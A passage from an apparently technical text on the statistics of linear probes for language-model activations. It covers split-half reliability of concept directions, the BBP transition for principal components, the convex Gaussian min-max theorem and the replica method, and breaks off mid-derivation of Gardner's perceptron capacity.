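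More data improves the accuracy sooner than it improves the direction. Raising the overlap to 0.9 takes about 4,400 labelled examples. The accuracy is then 96.4%, within 1.3 points of the best possible, but the direction is still 26 degrees off. Raising the overlap to 0.99 takes about 50,000 examples.

### Estimating the overlap by splitting the data

The overlap formula depends on ‖μ‖, which a researcher does not know, but one can fit the direction twice on independent samples and compare the results. The two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so m̂₁·m̂₂ ≈ ‖μ‖², and the cosine between the two estimates is ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + p/n). This is the square of each estimate's overlap with μ. In the example it is 0.28, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Both samples came from the same μ, so a cosine this low does not by itself show that the network lacks a consistent direction for the concept.

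In practice, one splits the n labelled examples into halves and measures the cosine r between the two fitted directions. Each half has n/2 examples, so r = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + 2p/n). Solving for the overlap of the direction fitted on all n examples gives

$$\cos(\hat m,\mu)=\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

The expression 2r/(1 + r) is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves.

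In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured r for sentiment directions in four language models. They paired pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic, with about 30 pairs in each half of the data and no topic in both halves. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

| Language | Measured r | Implied overlap, both halves together |
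|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 0.43–0.76 |

Probes nevertheless classified Yoruba sentiment above chance in every model. For the smallest Gemma 4 model, r was 0.10 and a logistic probe at the same layer was 63% accurate. In all 23 comparisons, mean differences also agreed better across halves than logistic weights did. This fits the optimality result, although Said and colleagues tried only one penalty.

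They caution that the assumptions behind Spearman-Brown may not hold for activations, and their data give reason to doubt them. For Yoruba in that Gemma model, r ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on which topics they used to choose the layer and which to evaluate it. With thousands of equally noisy coordinates, r should vary by a few hundredths at most. Perhaps a few high-variance directions dominate the noise, or different topics do not share one true direction.

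Splitting the data also reveals only random error. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, another of the models, one direction was highly reproducible, with an r of 0.94, but had almost nothing to do with sentiment. Its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997.

Noise also lowers the cosine between directions for two different concepts. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares such cosines with the split-half agreement of each direction instead of with 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies emotion directions in a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The direction for angry speech, fitted on half of the ten speakers, had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other half and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. If surprise is about as reproducible as anger, correcting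 for noise raises the cosine between them from 0.60 to roughly 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, so the underlying directions are almost the same.

This requires independent samples. When two emotion directions came from the same speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the speakers rather than the emotions. In an extreme case, both directions subtract the same "neutral" mean. Their expected cosine is then about 0.5 with equal sample sizes, even with no signal.

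### Accuracy and overlap under unequal variances

Real activations have unequal variances, so let the noise have a general covariance Σ. The squared length of ε is then close to tr Σ/n, where tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, and

$$\cos^2(\hat m,\mu)=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}.$$

The true direction here is μ itself, not the best separating direction Σ⁻¹μ. The split-half formula stays the same. Accuracy, however, depends on different features of Σ. The score m̂·h of a new activation has mean ±‖μ‖² and variance m̂ᵀΣm̂, which is close to μᵀΣμ + tr Σ²/n. So

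$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma\mu+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2/n}}\right).$$

*Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) bounds the error using the same ratio of squared mean to variance, but leaves the constants unspecified, so its bound doesn't give numerical values like those below. All three probes have p = 4,096 and an overlap of 0.53.

| n | ‖μ‖ | Noise variances | Accuracy |
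|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | all equal to 1 | 98% |
| 400 | 2 | all equal to 1 | 86% |
| 400 | 2 | 64 directions at 32.5, the rest at 0.5, with μ among the rest | 62% |

The overlap depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, and the accuracy depends on the sum of their squares. Thousands of weak directions can together turn m̂ far away from μ, while each adds very little to the variance of the score. The probe in the top row therefore classifies almost perfectly even though it points 58 degrees away from the true direction. In the bottom row, 64 strong directions hold half of the total variance but 98.5% of the sum of squares, and errors along them make the probe inaccurate. The best separating direction would be 99.8% accurate there, so a probe's low accuracy does not mean that the concept is hard to read.

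### Principal components and the BBP transition

Without labels, we can look for the direction in which the activations vary most. In the mixture with unit noise, the covariance of unlabelled activations is I + μμᵀ. The variance is 1 + ‖μ‖² along μ and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. Statisticians call this a *spiked covariance model*. We write θ = ‖μ‖² for the strength of the spike, v for the unit vector along μ, and γ = p/n for the inverse of the sample ratio.

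By the Marchenko-Pastur law, noise alone produces sample variances of up to (1 + √γ)², which can hide a weak spike. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the others exactly when θ > √γ. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with n ≥ p. They conjectured the same threshold for real data, and other mathematicians later confirmed it. The change at θ = √γ is called the *BBP transition*, after their initials.

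Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives both the eigenvalue and the overlap from the resolvent. A slightly shorter derivation uses the effective penalty from ridge regression. Choose coordinates so that v is the first axis. Let C be the sample covariance of the other coordinates, which contain only noise, and let b hold their sample covariances with the first. Scale the top eigenvector so that its first entry is 1, and call its other entries u. If ℓ is the top eigenvalue, the eigenvector equation becomes

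$$u=(\ell I-C)^{-1}b,\qquad \ell=1+\theta+b\cdot u.$$

The first coordinate is independent of the others, so b·u settles down to (1 + θ)T, where

$$T=\frac1n\sum_j\frac{c_j}{\ell-c_j}$$

and the cⱼ are the eigenvalues of C. This gives ℓ = (1 + θ)(1 + T).

A second equation comes from noticing that T is −d̂₁/n for a ridge penalty of −ℓ. Substituting that into the equation for κ, with all true variances equal to 1, gives ℓ = (1 + T)(1 + γ/T). The two equations agree only if T = γ/θ, so

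$$\ell=(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right).$$

The threshold follows from the range of T. As ℓ falls from infinity to (1 + √γ)², the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues, T rises from 0 to √γ. The solution T = γ/θ is in this range only if θ > √γ. For a weaker spike, the top eigenvalue stays at that edge.

The first entry of the eigenvector is 1, so its squared overlap with v is 1/(1 + ‖u‖²). Averaging ‖u‖² in the same way gives −(1 + θ) dT/dℓ, which equals (1 + θ)γ/(θ² − γ). Hence

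$$\cos^2(u_1,v)=\frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta}\quad\text{if }\theta>\sqrt\gamma,\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where u₁ is the top principal component.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows both cases in simulations with p = 500 and n = 1,000, where the threshold is θ = 0.71. With θ = 1.5, one eigenvalue separates from the rest. The formula gives its value as 3.33, which is above both the true variance of 2.5 and the noise edge of 2.91. With θ = 0.5, no eigenvalue separates.

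### What labels are worth

Since θ = ‖μ‖², the squared overlap of the difference of means is 1/(1 + γ/θ). The principal component has the same squared overlap multiplied by 1 − γ/θ², so not having labels reduces the squared overlap by exactly this factor. The table compares the two estimates at γ = 4, for example with 1,024 texts in 4,096 dimensions. The accuracy of the principal component assumes that we know which sign corresponds to yes.

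| | θ = 4 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, difference of means | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Overlap, top principal component | 0.61 | 0 |
| Accuracy, difference of means | 92% | 74% |
| Accuracy, top principal component | 89% | 50% |
| Accuracy, true direction | 98% | 89% |

Labels improve the estimate modestly when the concept is strong, but when it is weak, the estimated direction can be useful with labels and random without them. With ‖μ‖ = 0.5, the principal component carries no information about the concept's direction until n exceeds p/θ², or 65,536 texts. The difference of means already has an overlap of 0.89 at that sample size.

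No unsupervised method can remove the threshold in this model. Lelarge and Miolane computed the best accuracy that any method can achieve, and for n = p without labels, it stays at chance until θ reaches 1, the BBP threshold. They also found that when only some examples are labelled, the unlabelled ones add almost nothing below the threshold. Well above it, the unlabelled examples alone do nearly as well as both kinds together, so combining them helps most near the threshold.

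These formulas assume equal noise variances, and the details change for other noise spectra. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) shows that if the noise eigenvalues thin out fast enough towards their upper edge, the overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold instead of rising from zero. Very strong spikes may also have no threshold in practice. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) keeps n fixed while the spike variances grow with p, and shows that sample components then always retain some information about the true ones. For a single spike, the result matches the BBP formula with γ/θ² set to zero, so the principal component is as good as the difference of means.

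For real activations, the larger problem is that the strongest spike usually does not correspond to the concept of interest. In the birth-year data of Emneby and colleagues, the variance along the top component was thousands of times the variance along the ridge probe. PCA would find that component accurately from few texts, but it would be the wrong direction for reading off birth years.

### How many components to keep

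A less risky use of PCA is to keep many components and train a probe to weight them. Njaradi and colleagues analyse this method for n_u unlabelled and n_l labelled examples, whose covariance has one spike, with m components kept. Their formulas give the error for any m, but the two extremes of m explain most of the behaviour.

Suppose the target lies along the spike, and let c be the squared BBP overlap of the top component. Keeping only that component misses a fraction (1 − c)/(1 + θc) of the target's variance. Keeping all p components gives ordinary unpenalised regression, whose error depends on the number of labelled examples, n_l, but not on the number of unlabelled examples, n_u. For p = 4,096, θ = 4, n_l = 1,024 and a squared coefficient norm of nine times the label noise variance, the excess error with all components is 19% of the target's variance. The top component alone does better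 once c exceeds 0.45, which requires about 1,310 unlabelled examples. Between the BBP threshold of 256 unlabelled examples and 1,310, the top component contains information about the target, but keeping it alone gives a larger error than keeping all components.

Repeating this comparison for other values of n_l traces one boundary of a phase diagram with n_u and n_l as its axes. It separates the region where few components are best from one where both kinds of data are scarce and it is best to keep nearly everything. Another boundary marks where labels become so plentiful that discarding components stops helping. With unlimited unlabelled data it is at

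$$n_l=p\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2(1-r^2)}\right),$$

where r now denotes the cosine between the target β and the spike, and σ² is the label noise. With r² = 0.9 and ‖β‖² = 9σ², one should keep all components once n_l exceeds 2.1p. With ‖β‖² = σ² it takes 11p, because noisier labels make the weak components less useful. Both boundaries are approximate, since one compares only the extreme choices of m and the other asks only whether dropping a few components would help.

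The diagram also contains a broad region where one more unlabelled example reduces the error more than one more labelled example. Adding a ridge penalty shrinks the region where discarding components helps, so discarding them has less advantage for probes that already have a penalty.

On simulated data with p = 200, the predicted best m for PCA differed from the measured one by 8% of p on average. When an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input through m units) replaced PCA, the gap was 9% for a linear autoencoder and 19% for a nonlinear one.

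In the tests on Pythia models, replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones lowered the average best m from 185 to 99 in Pythia-70M and from 321 to 147 in Pythia-410M. On WNLI, the smallest of the nine datasets, the best m instead rose from 8 to 35 in Pythia-70M. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to WNLI having only 634 training examples and to peculiarities of its validation set, a plausible explanation that they proposed after seeing the result.

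These experiments do not test the BBP threshold itself. They used the number of pretraining steps as a proxy for the number of unlabelled examples, but later checkpoints differ in the network as well as in the quality of the components. For the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, the components computed from pretraining text used between 2,048 and 102,400 texts, so n_u was always at least four times p. The experiments also did not involve computing the best m for a given task in advance. In the same model with clean labels, the best m averaged 17 for judging grammaticality and 364 for judging whether one sentence implies another. Predicting that difference would require knowing how each task aligns with the components, which the unlabelled data do not provide.

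## The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

Unlike a ridge probe or a difference of class means, a logistic probe or an ℓ1-penalised sparse code has no explicit formula and is defined only as the minimiser of an objective. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) lets us analyse such estimates by simplifying the minimisation, usually to one over a few scalars.

### Gordon's comparison

The theorem applies to a *primary problem* of the form

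$$V=\min_{w\in W}\max_{u\in U}\;u^{\top}Gw+\psi(w,u),$$

where G is an n × p matrix of independent standard normal entries, w has p entries and u has n. The sets W and U are closed and bounded, and ψ is a continuous function that does not involve G. The *auxiliary problem* is

$$V_{\text{aux}}=\min_{w\in W}\max_{u\in U}\;\|w\|\,g\cdot u+\|u\|\,\xi\cdot w+\psi(w,u),$$

where g and ξ are independent standard normal vectors with n and p entries. With n = 8,192 and p = 4,096, the primary problem contains 33.6 million random numbers and the auxiliary problem 12,288.

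An inequality that Gordon proved in 1985 connects the two. Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*, restate it for two tables A and B of Gaussian variables with mean zero, where corresponding entries have equal variance. Suppose that entries in the same row are no more correlated in A than in B, and that entries in different rows are no less correlated in A than in B. Then for every c,

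$$P\Big(\min_i\max_j A_{ij}\ge c\Big)\;\ge\;P\Big(\min_i\max_j B_{ij}\ge c\Big).$$

The threshold may also differ from entry to entry, which is how ψ enters. Intuitively, the minimum over rows tends to be lower when the rows vary independently, because one of them is then likely to be unusually low. The rows of A move together more, so their minimum is higher.

Here each w is a row and each u a column. The term uᵀGw has only half the variance of the random part of the auxiliary problem, so Gordon's argument adds γ‖w‖‖u‖ to it, where γ is one more standard normal number. The covariance between the entries for (w, u) and (w′, u′) then exceeds the auxiliary one by

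$$\big(\|w\|\|w'\|-w\cdot w'\big)\big(\|u\|\|u'\|-u\cdot u'\big).$$

This product is never negative, and it is zero when w = w′, so the conditions hold. It remains to remove γ. Half of the time γ is negative, and a negative γ can only lower the value of the problem. Removing it therefore costs at most a factor of 2:

$$P(V<c)\;\le\;2\,P(V_{\text{aux}}\le c).$$

For example, the smallest singular value of G is the value of the primary problem with ψ = 0 and with w and u on unit spheres. The corresponding auxiliary value is ‖g‖ − ‖ξ‖, or about √n − √p, which is 35.0 for n = 4,000 and p = 800. Squaring this and dividing by n gives 0.31, the lower edge of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi, 2014) shows that the singular value falls more than t below √n − √p with probability at most 4exp(−t²/4), which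 is under 0.8% for t = 5. *Mathematics of Data Science* also gives a version of Gordon's inequality for expected values, which does not need γ in this example because it compares only the variances of differences between entries.

### What convexity adds

Gordon's inequality implies that V is unlikely to be much smaller than the auxiliary value, but V could still be much larger. Stojnic had the idea of combining the inequality with convexity to bound V from above as well, and the 2014 paper turned this idea into a general theorem.

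Suppose that W and U are convex sets and that the objective is convex in w and concave in u. One can then exchange the minimum and the maximum in the primary problem without changing its value, so

$$-V=\min_{u\in U}\max_{w\in W}\;-u^{\top}Gw-\psi(w,u).$$

This has the same form as before with the roles of w and u reversed, and −G has the same distribution as G. Applying Gordon's inequality a second time bounds −V from below, and so bounds V from above. The auxiliary problem is generally not convex in w and concave in u, so its minimum and maximum might not be exchangeable. But the proof only needs the fact that a max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max. The result is P(V > c) ≤ 2P(V_aux ≥ c), and the two bounds together give

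$$P(|V-\mu|>t)\;\le\;2\,P(|V_{\text{aux}}-\mu|\ge t)$$

for any μ and any t > 0. If the auxiliary value settles down to a number, the primary value settles down to the same number.

This holds at every n and p, not only in the limit. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (2026) lists as one of the theorem's strengths that it can handle tail probabilities of any size. But the convexity requirement limits the theorem. Unit spheres are not convex, so the theorem gives only the lower bound on the smallest singular value, and showing that this bound is tight requires a different result from random matrix theory.

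### From the minimum to the minimiser

The value V is the training loss, but a researcher fitting a probe wants to know about the fitted weights, and the theorem gives information about these too. Let S be an open set of weight vectors with some property, for example those whose distance from the true weights is within 0.01 of a predicted value. If removing S from W raises the value of the auxiliary problem by a fixed margin, then it also raises the value of the primary problem, so the primary minimiser must be in S.

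The proof needs convexity for the upper bound on the unrestricted loss, but not for the lower bound on the loss outside S. This matters because removing S from a convex set usually leaves a set that is not convex. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (2026) makes the same point. Thrampoulidis and colleagues quantify the argument in their 2016 work on M-estimators. If each of the two auxiliary estimates fails with probability at most 1%, the minimiser is in S with probability at least 96%.

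The 2014 version covered only the length of the minimiser and required the auxiliary loss to grow quadratically away from its minimum. The 2016 version works for any open set S, so it can also establish the minimiser's overlap with the true direction.

### Least squares in five steps

Suppose we have n > p examples with independent standard normal inputs and labels y = Xβ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² per example. Least squares is a good test of the method because it has an explicit solution. The derivation has five steps, which also work for other losses.

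1. Rewrite the objective in terms of the error e = w − β. Minimising the squared length of y − Xw is the same as minimising its length, which is ‖Xe − ε‖.

2. Write the loss as a maximum over a dual vector u with one entry per example, so that X appears only in the product uᵀXe. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with any u of length at most 1, so the problem becomes
$$\min_e\max_{\|u\|\le1}\;u^{\top}Xe-u\cdot\varepsilon .$$

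3. Replace uᵀXe with ‖e‖ g·u + ‖u‖ ξ·e to get the auxiliary problem.

4. Fix the lengths of the vectors and optimise over their directions. The best u points along ‖e‖g − ε and has length 1. Among errors of length α, the best e points directly away from ξ. Only one scalar remains:
$$\min_{\alpha\ge0}\;\|\alpha g-\varepsilon\|-\alpha\|\xi\| .$$

5. Replace the random lengths with their limits and set the derivative to zero. The objective becomes √(n(α² + σ²)) − α√p, and its minimum is at
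$$\alpha^2=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n-p}.$$

The inputs have variance 1, so α² is also the excess prediction error, the test error above the unavoidable σ². When n = 2p, α² equals σ².

The random matrix formula gives the same answer. As λ → 0 with n > p, the effective penalty κ goes to zero and d₂ goes to p, so the risk is σ²/(1 − p/n). For n = 2p this is 2σ², or an excess of σ² after subtracting the label noise. The minimum value of the auxiliary problem, σ√(n − p), corresponds to a training error of σ²(1 − p/n) per example, which also agrees. These formulas predicted the errors of Emneby and colleagues' birth-year probe. For Gaussian inputs the exact expected excess is σ²p/(n − p − 1), so with 200 examples and 100 dimensions the limit is off by 1%.

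The least-squares case also shows how the minimiser argument works. With σ = 1, p = 4,096 and n = 2p, the limiting auxiliary loss reaches its minimum of 64 at an error length of α = 1. If we exclude error lengths between 0.5 and 1.5, the lowest remaining loss is 67.2. The gap between these two losses grows like √p, while their random fluctuations stay at about 1, so in high dimensions an error length outside 0.5 to 1.5 is extremely unlikely.

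The direction of the error gives the overlap. The auxiliary error points away from the random vector ξ, so it is almost perpendicular to β, and

$$\cos^2(\hat w,\beta)=\frac{\|\beta\|^2}{\|\beta\|^2+\alpha^2}.$$

If the inputs have equal variances, ‖β‖² = 9σ² and n = 2p, the overlap is 0.95. For a general covariance Σ, we apply the theorem to Σ^{1/2}e instead of e. The excess prediction error is unchanged, but the squared length of e becomes α² times the average of 1/sᵢ over the eigenvalues sᵢ of Σ. With 100 directions of variance 20 and 3,996 of variance 0.1, that average is 9.8 and the overlap falls from 0.95 to 0.69.

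### Other losses and penalties

Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi carried out these steps for nearly any convex loss and penalty. To state their result, let θ = √p β, so that a typical true coefficient has size of order 1 as p grows, and consider

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\!\left(y_i-\frac{x_i\cdot w}{\sqrt p}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}f(w_j).$$

With squared loss, ℓ(v) = v²/2, f(w) = w²/2 gives ridge regression and f(w) = |w| gives the lasso, which sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The absolute loss, ℓ(v) = |v|, is less sensitive than squared loss to a few very wrong labels.

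The loss and the penalty each enter through a *Moreau envelope*. For the loss, this is

$$\operatorname{env}_{\ell}(r;\tau)=\min_v\left\{\frac{(r-v)^2}{2\tau}+\ell(v)\right\}.$$

The envelope at r is the smallest value, over all points v, of the loss at v plus a penalty for moving from r to v. The penalty is smaller when τ is larger. The minimizing v is the *proximal point* of r, written prox_ℓ(r; τ). For squared loss, the proximal point is r/(1 + τ). For absolute loss, it is r moved towards zero by τ, or zero if |r| is smaller than τ. The envelope of |v| is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out, so it has no corner, unlike |v| itself.

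The proximal point gives the probe's error on a training example. The probe's error on an example it has not seen is r = αZ₁ + ε, where Z₁ is standard normal, αZ₁ comes from the error in the weights and ε is the label noise. Adding that example to the training set adjusts the fit and shrinks the error to v = prox_ℓ(r; τ). With squared loss, v = r/(1 + τ), where τ = p/(n − p) if there is no penalty. This is the leave-one-out relation from ridge regression, with τ in place of t.

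The penalty acts similarly on the coefficients. Each fitted coefficient behaves like the proximal point, for the penalty f, of its true value plus Gaussian noise, θ + cZ₂. Taking the proximal point shrinks every coefficient by the same factor for ridge and sets small ones to zero for the lasso. The theorem turns the full fit into many one-dimensional problems of this kind, linked by a few shared constants.

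Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that the mean squared error per coefficient, ‖ŵ − θ‖²/p, converges to α², where α solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\tau_1}\max_{b,\tau_2}\;\frac{b\tau_1}{2}+\delta L\!\left(\alpha,\frac{\tau_1}{b}\right)-\frac{\alpha\tau_2}{2}-\frac{\alpha b^2}{2\tau_2}+\lambda F\!\left(\frac{\alpha b}{\tau_2},\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\tau_2}\right).$$

Here δ = n/p. The loss and the label noise affect the result only through L(α, τ), the average of env_ℓ(αZ₁ + ε; τ) − ℓ(ε). The penalty and the true coefficients affect it only through F(c, τ), the average of env_f(θ + cZ₂; τ) − f(θ). Of the four scalars, α is the scaled length of the error and b is the scaled length of the dual vector. The other two come from the identity ‖a‖ = min over τ of τ/2 + ‖a‖²/(2τ), which turns lengths into sums of squares so that each example and each coefficient can be treated separately.

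Setting the derivatives to zero gives four fixed-point equations. With τ = τ₁/b and ν = τ₂/α, they are

$$\alpha^2=\mathbb E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big],\qquad \tau b=\mathbb E\big[\hat\theta Z_2\big],\qquad b^2=\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\ell'(v)^2\big],\qquad \nu\alpha=\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\ell'(v)Z_1\big],$$

where v = prox_ℓ(αZ₁ + ε; τ) and θ̂ = prox_f(θ + (b/ν)Z₂; λ/ν). For a loss with corners, ℓ′(v) stands for (r − v)/τ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues solve the equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly substituting it into the right-hand sides. This converged in their experiments, though they have no general proof that it must.

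The equations can be used to compare losses numerically. With Gaussian label noise, no penalty and n = 2p, the excess error is 1.49σ² for the absolute loss and σ² for least squares. If instead 10% of the labels have large errors and the rest are exact, still with n = 2p, the equations for the absolute loss have the solution α = 0, so the fit recovers the true weights perfectly. Least squares has an excess error equal to the noise variance. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that squared loss cannot recover the weights perfectly from noisy labels with any penalty of this form.

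For ridge regression with squared loss and the best λ, the equations have a closed-form solution. If the true coefficients and the label noise both have variance 1, it is

$$\alpha^2=\tfrac12\left(-\delta+\sqrt{(1-\delta)^2+2(\delta+1)+1}\right).$$

At n = p/2 this gives an excess error of 0.78 and a total test error of 1.78, the same as random matrix theory gave for this case. At n = 2p the excess is 0.41, less than half that of unpenalised least squares. If the true coefficients are Gaussian, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error.

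Prior knowledge about the weights also fits into the framework. Suppose that the possible errors e form a convex cone. In step 4 of the least-squares derivation, the only change is that the length of ξ becomes the length of its projection onto that cone. If the average squared length of this projection is D, the *statistical dimension* of the cone, the excess error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2D}{n-D}.$$

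For example, if the weights must be non-negative and nearly all of the true weights are zero, D is about p/2. With n = 2p, this constraint reduces the excess error from σ² to about σ²/3. The formula also holds when n < p, as long as n exceeds D. A similar calculation gives the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse vector by ℓ1 minimization.

In simulations with p = 768, the predicted errors were close to the averages of five runs for both n = 0.7p and n = 1.2p. They stayed close when Thrampoulidis and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with random entries of ±1. The formulas are usually accurate once the dimensions reach a few hundred, so a language model's activations are large enough for them.

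### What the theorem assumes, and what later work relaxes

The M-estimator theorem assumes a convex objective, independent examples with Gaussian inputs, and a penalty λ chosen before seeing the data. It also assumes each label is a linear function of the input, plus noise. Yes/no labels from a logistic model do not have this form, because the label depends on the input in the direction of β. Gao and colleagues separate that direction from the other p − 1 and apply the CGMT to the rest to get their three equations for logistic probes.

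Convexity is the hardest condition to remove. If an objective has the min-max form but is not convex, Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the training loss, but the actual loss may be far higher. One workaround is to break the problem into convex pieces. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* does this for a linear classifier whose weights can take only two values, by analysing a sequence of linear programs. *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves a version of the CGMT for problems where the unknown is a matrix instead of a vector. Its two-sided bound still requires a convex-concave objective, so it does not apply to sparse autoencoder training.

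The standard theorem also needs a single Gaussian matrix with identically distributed rows. A two-class probe doesn't meet this condition if the classes have different covariances, since no single change of coordinates makes both equal to the identity. Akhtiamov and colleagues extend the theorem to a sum of k terms, each with its own Gaussian matrix and covariance. The factor of 2 in the bounds becomes 2ᵏ, which does not matter when k is fixed. They tested the result on ridge classifiers with 700 dimensions and 300 examples, and with 500 dimensions and 400 examples, where each class had one extra direction of high variance. Over penalties from 1 to 5,000, the predicted classification errors matched the simulated ones very closely. Removing the extra directions hardly changed the error, but they were random and unrelated to the class means. In a language model, a high-variance direction that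 differs between classes might well be related to the concept.

In *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025) allow dependence between examples. Their version of the theorem requires the covariance between coordinate j of example i and coordinate j′ of example i′ to be a sum of M products. Each product multiplies a number that depends only on the two coordinates by a number that depends only on the two examples. With M = 1, every coordinate has the same pattern of correlation across examples. The factor in the bounds is now 2^M, so M must stay small as the data grow. For logistic regression, they also prove that if examples are dependent only within blocks of fixed size, the dependence affects the limiting error only through covariances. Examples that are dependent but uncorrelated therefore give the same limiting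 error as independent ones.

Tokens from the same text form blocks of this kind, at least approximately, but Mallory and colleagues apply their theorem to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the original examples. Even there, finding the limiting error requires solving ten scalar equations instead of three or four. Their simulations used 200 original examples in 500 dimensions, with some groups of interchangeable coordinates. Training on copies with the coordinates shuffled within each group reduced the test error substantially, but shuffling only 80% of each group gave no clear improvement over using no copies.

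The basic theorem holds for one fixed λ, but researchers normally choose λ by comparing fits on the data. This makes little difference when they choose from a short list, because the predictions for all the candidates are likely to be accurate at once. Choosing from a continuous range requires a bound that holds for the whole range simultaneously. *HEDE* (Song, Lin and Sur, 2024) uses the CGMT to prove such bounds for ridge and the lasso, and its guarantees remain valid when the data determine both penalties. The paper estimates how much of a trait's variation is due to genetic differences, and its results also cover non-Gaussian inputs, such as gene counts of 0, 1 or 2. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the CGMT that is still a conjecture for general non-Gaussian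 data.

*Approximate message passing* also leads to these equations. The algorithm alternates between computing residuals and applying a proximal step to the coefficients. A correction term keeps the error in the coefficients approximately Gaussian at every iteration, so a recursion in a few scalars, called *state evolution*, tracks its size. When the algorithm converges to the minimiser, the fixed point of the recursion gives the limiting error. Yaakoubi and colleagues observe that random matrix theory, approximate message passing and the CGMT lead to essentially the same fixed-point equations for Gaussian inputs, and differ mainly in which cases they have been proved for. For unpenalised regression, Donoho and Montanari's proof by message passing required a smooth and strongly convex loss, which the CGMT does not. El Karoui's result for ridge penalties also needed a smoother loss than the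 CGMT does, but it covers inputs with independent non-Gaussian entries, which the CGMT alone does not.

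## The replica method and the capacity of linear readouts

Unlike the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, the replica method is not restricted to convex problems, and physicists used it on linear classifiers long before the theorem existed. Some of the method's steps are unproved, but proofs have since confirmed several of its best-known results. One is a limit on how many randomly labeled examples a linear readout can separate. A linear readout is a classifier that uses only the sign of w·h.

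### From one fit to many copies

Suppose that a fit minimises a loss L(w) that depends on random training data. The replica method first replaces the single minimiser with a random weight vector, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−L(w)/T). The number T is a *temperature*, and the normalising constant is

$$Z=\int e^{-L(w)/T}\,dw .$$

When T is close to zero, nearly all of the probability is near the minimiser, and −T log Z is close to the minimum loss.

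The typical loss therefore depends on the average of log Z over random data sets. Using the logarithm of the average Z instead would give a wrong answer, because a few unusual data sets can dominate that average. For example, if Z is e¹⁰ for half of the data sets and e²⁰ for the other half, the average of log Z is 15, but the logarithm of the average Z is 19.3.

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so the second step replaces it with averages of powers:

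$$\mathbb E\log Z=\lim_{k\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^k]-1}{k}.$$

If k is a whole number, Zᵏ is an integral over k weight vectors, called *replicas*, that share the same data. For a random Gaussian input x, the scores w₁·x, …, w_k·x are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the inner products of the replicas. After averaging over the data, the integrand therefore depends on the weights only through the inner products w_a·w_b/p, which physicists call overlaps. This third step turns an integral over thousands of weights into an integral over a few overlaps, and for large p a single set of overlaps dominates it.

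Finding that set requires a guess, usually *replica symmetry*, which assumes that the copies are interchangeable, so every pair has the same overlap q. The formula then contains k as an ordinary number. The last step is to let k go to zero and solve for q and any other remaining scalars.

Three of these steps lack a general justification. The method derives the formula for positive integers k but uses it near k = 0, and a function's values at the integers don't determine its values in between. The method also takes p to infinity before k goes to zero, although the definition has the limits in the other order. Finally, it assumes replica symmetry, which doesn't always hold.

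### How many random labels a readout can fit

Elizabeth Gardner, a British physicist, applied the method to the *perceptron*, the simplest linear classifier, in 1988. Take n points in p dimensions whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and label each point by a coin flip. A weight vector w of length √p separates them with margin κ if

$$\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\sqrt p}\ge\kappa\quad\text{for every }i.$$

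In this section, κ is the required distance from the separating hyperplane, not the effective penalty from ridge regression. Gardner asked what fraction V of all weight vectors satisfies these conditions, so V replaces Z.

Vᵏ is the probability that k random weight vectors all separate the data. If each pair of them has overlap q, their scores on one example share a common part √q z and each has an independent part of variance 1 − q, where z is standard normal. Given z, the scores exceed κ independently of one another. Each does so with probability H((κ − √q z)/√(1 − q)), where H is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The requirement that the k vectors have overlap q adds a geometric factor, the determinant of their matrix of overlaps raised to the power p/2. For small k, the two parts combine into

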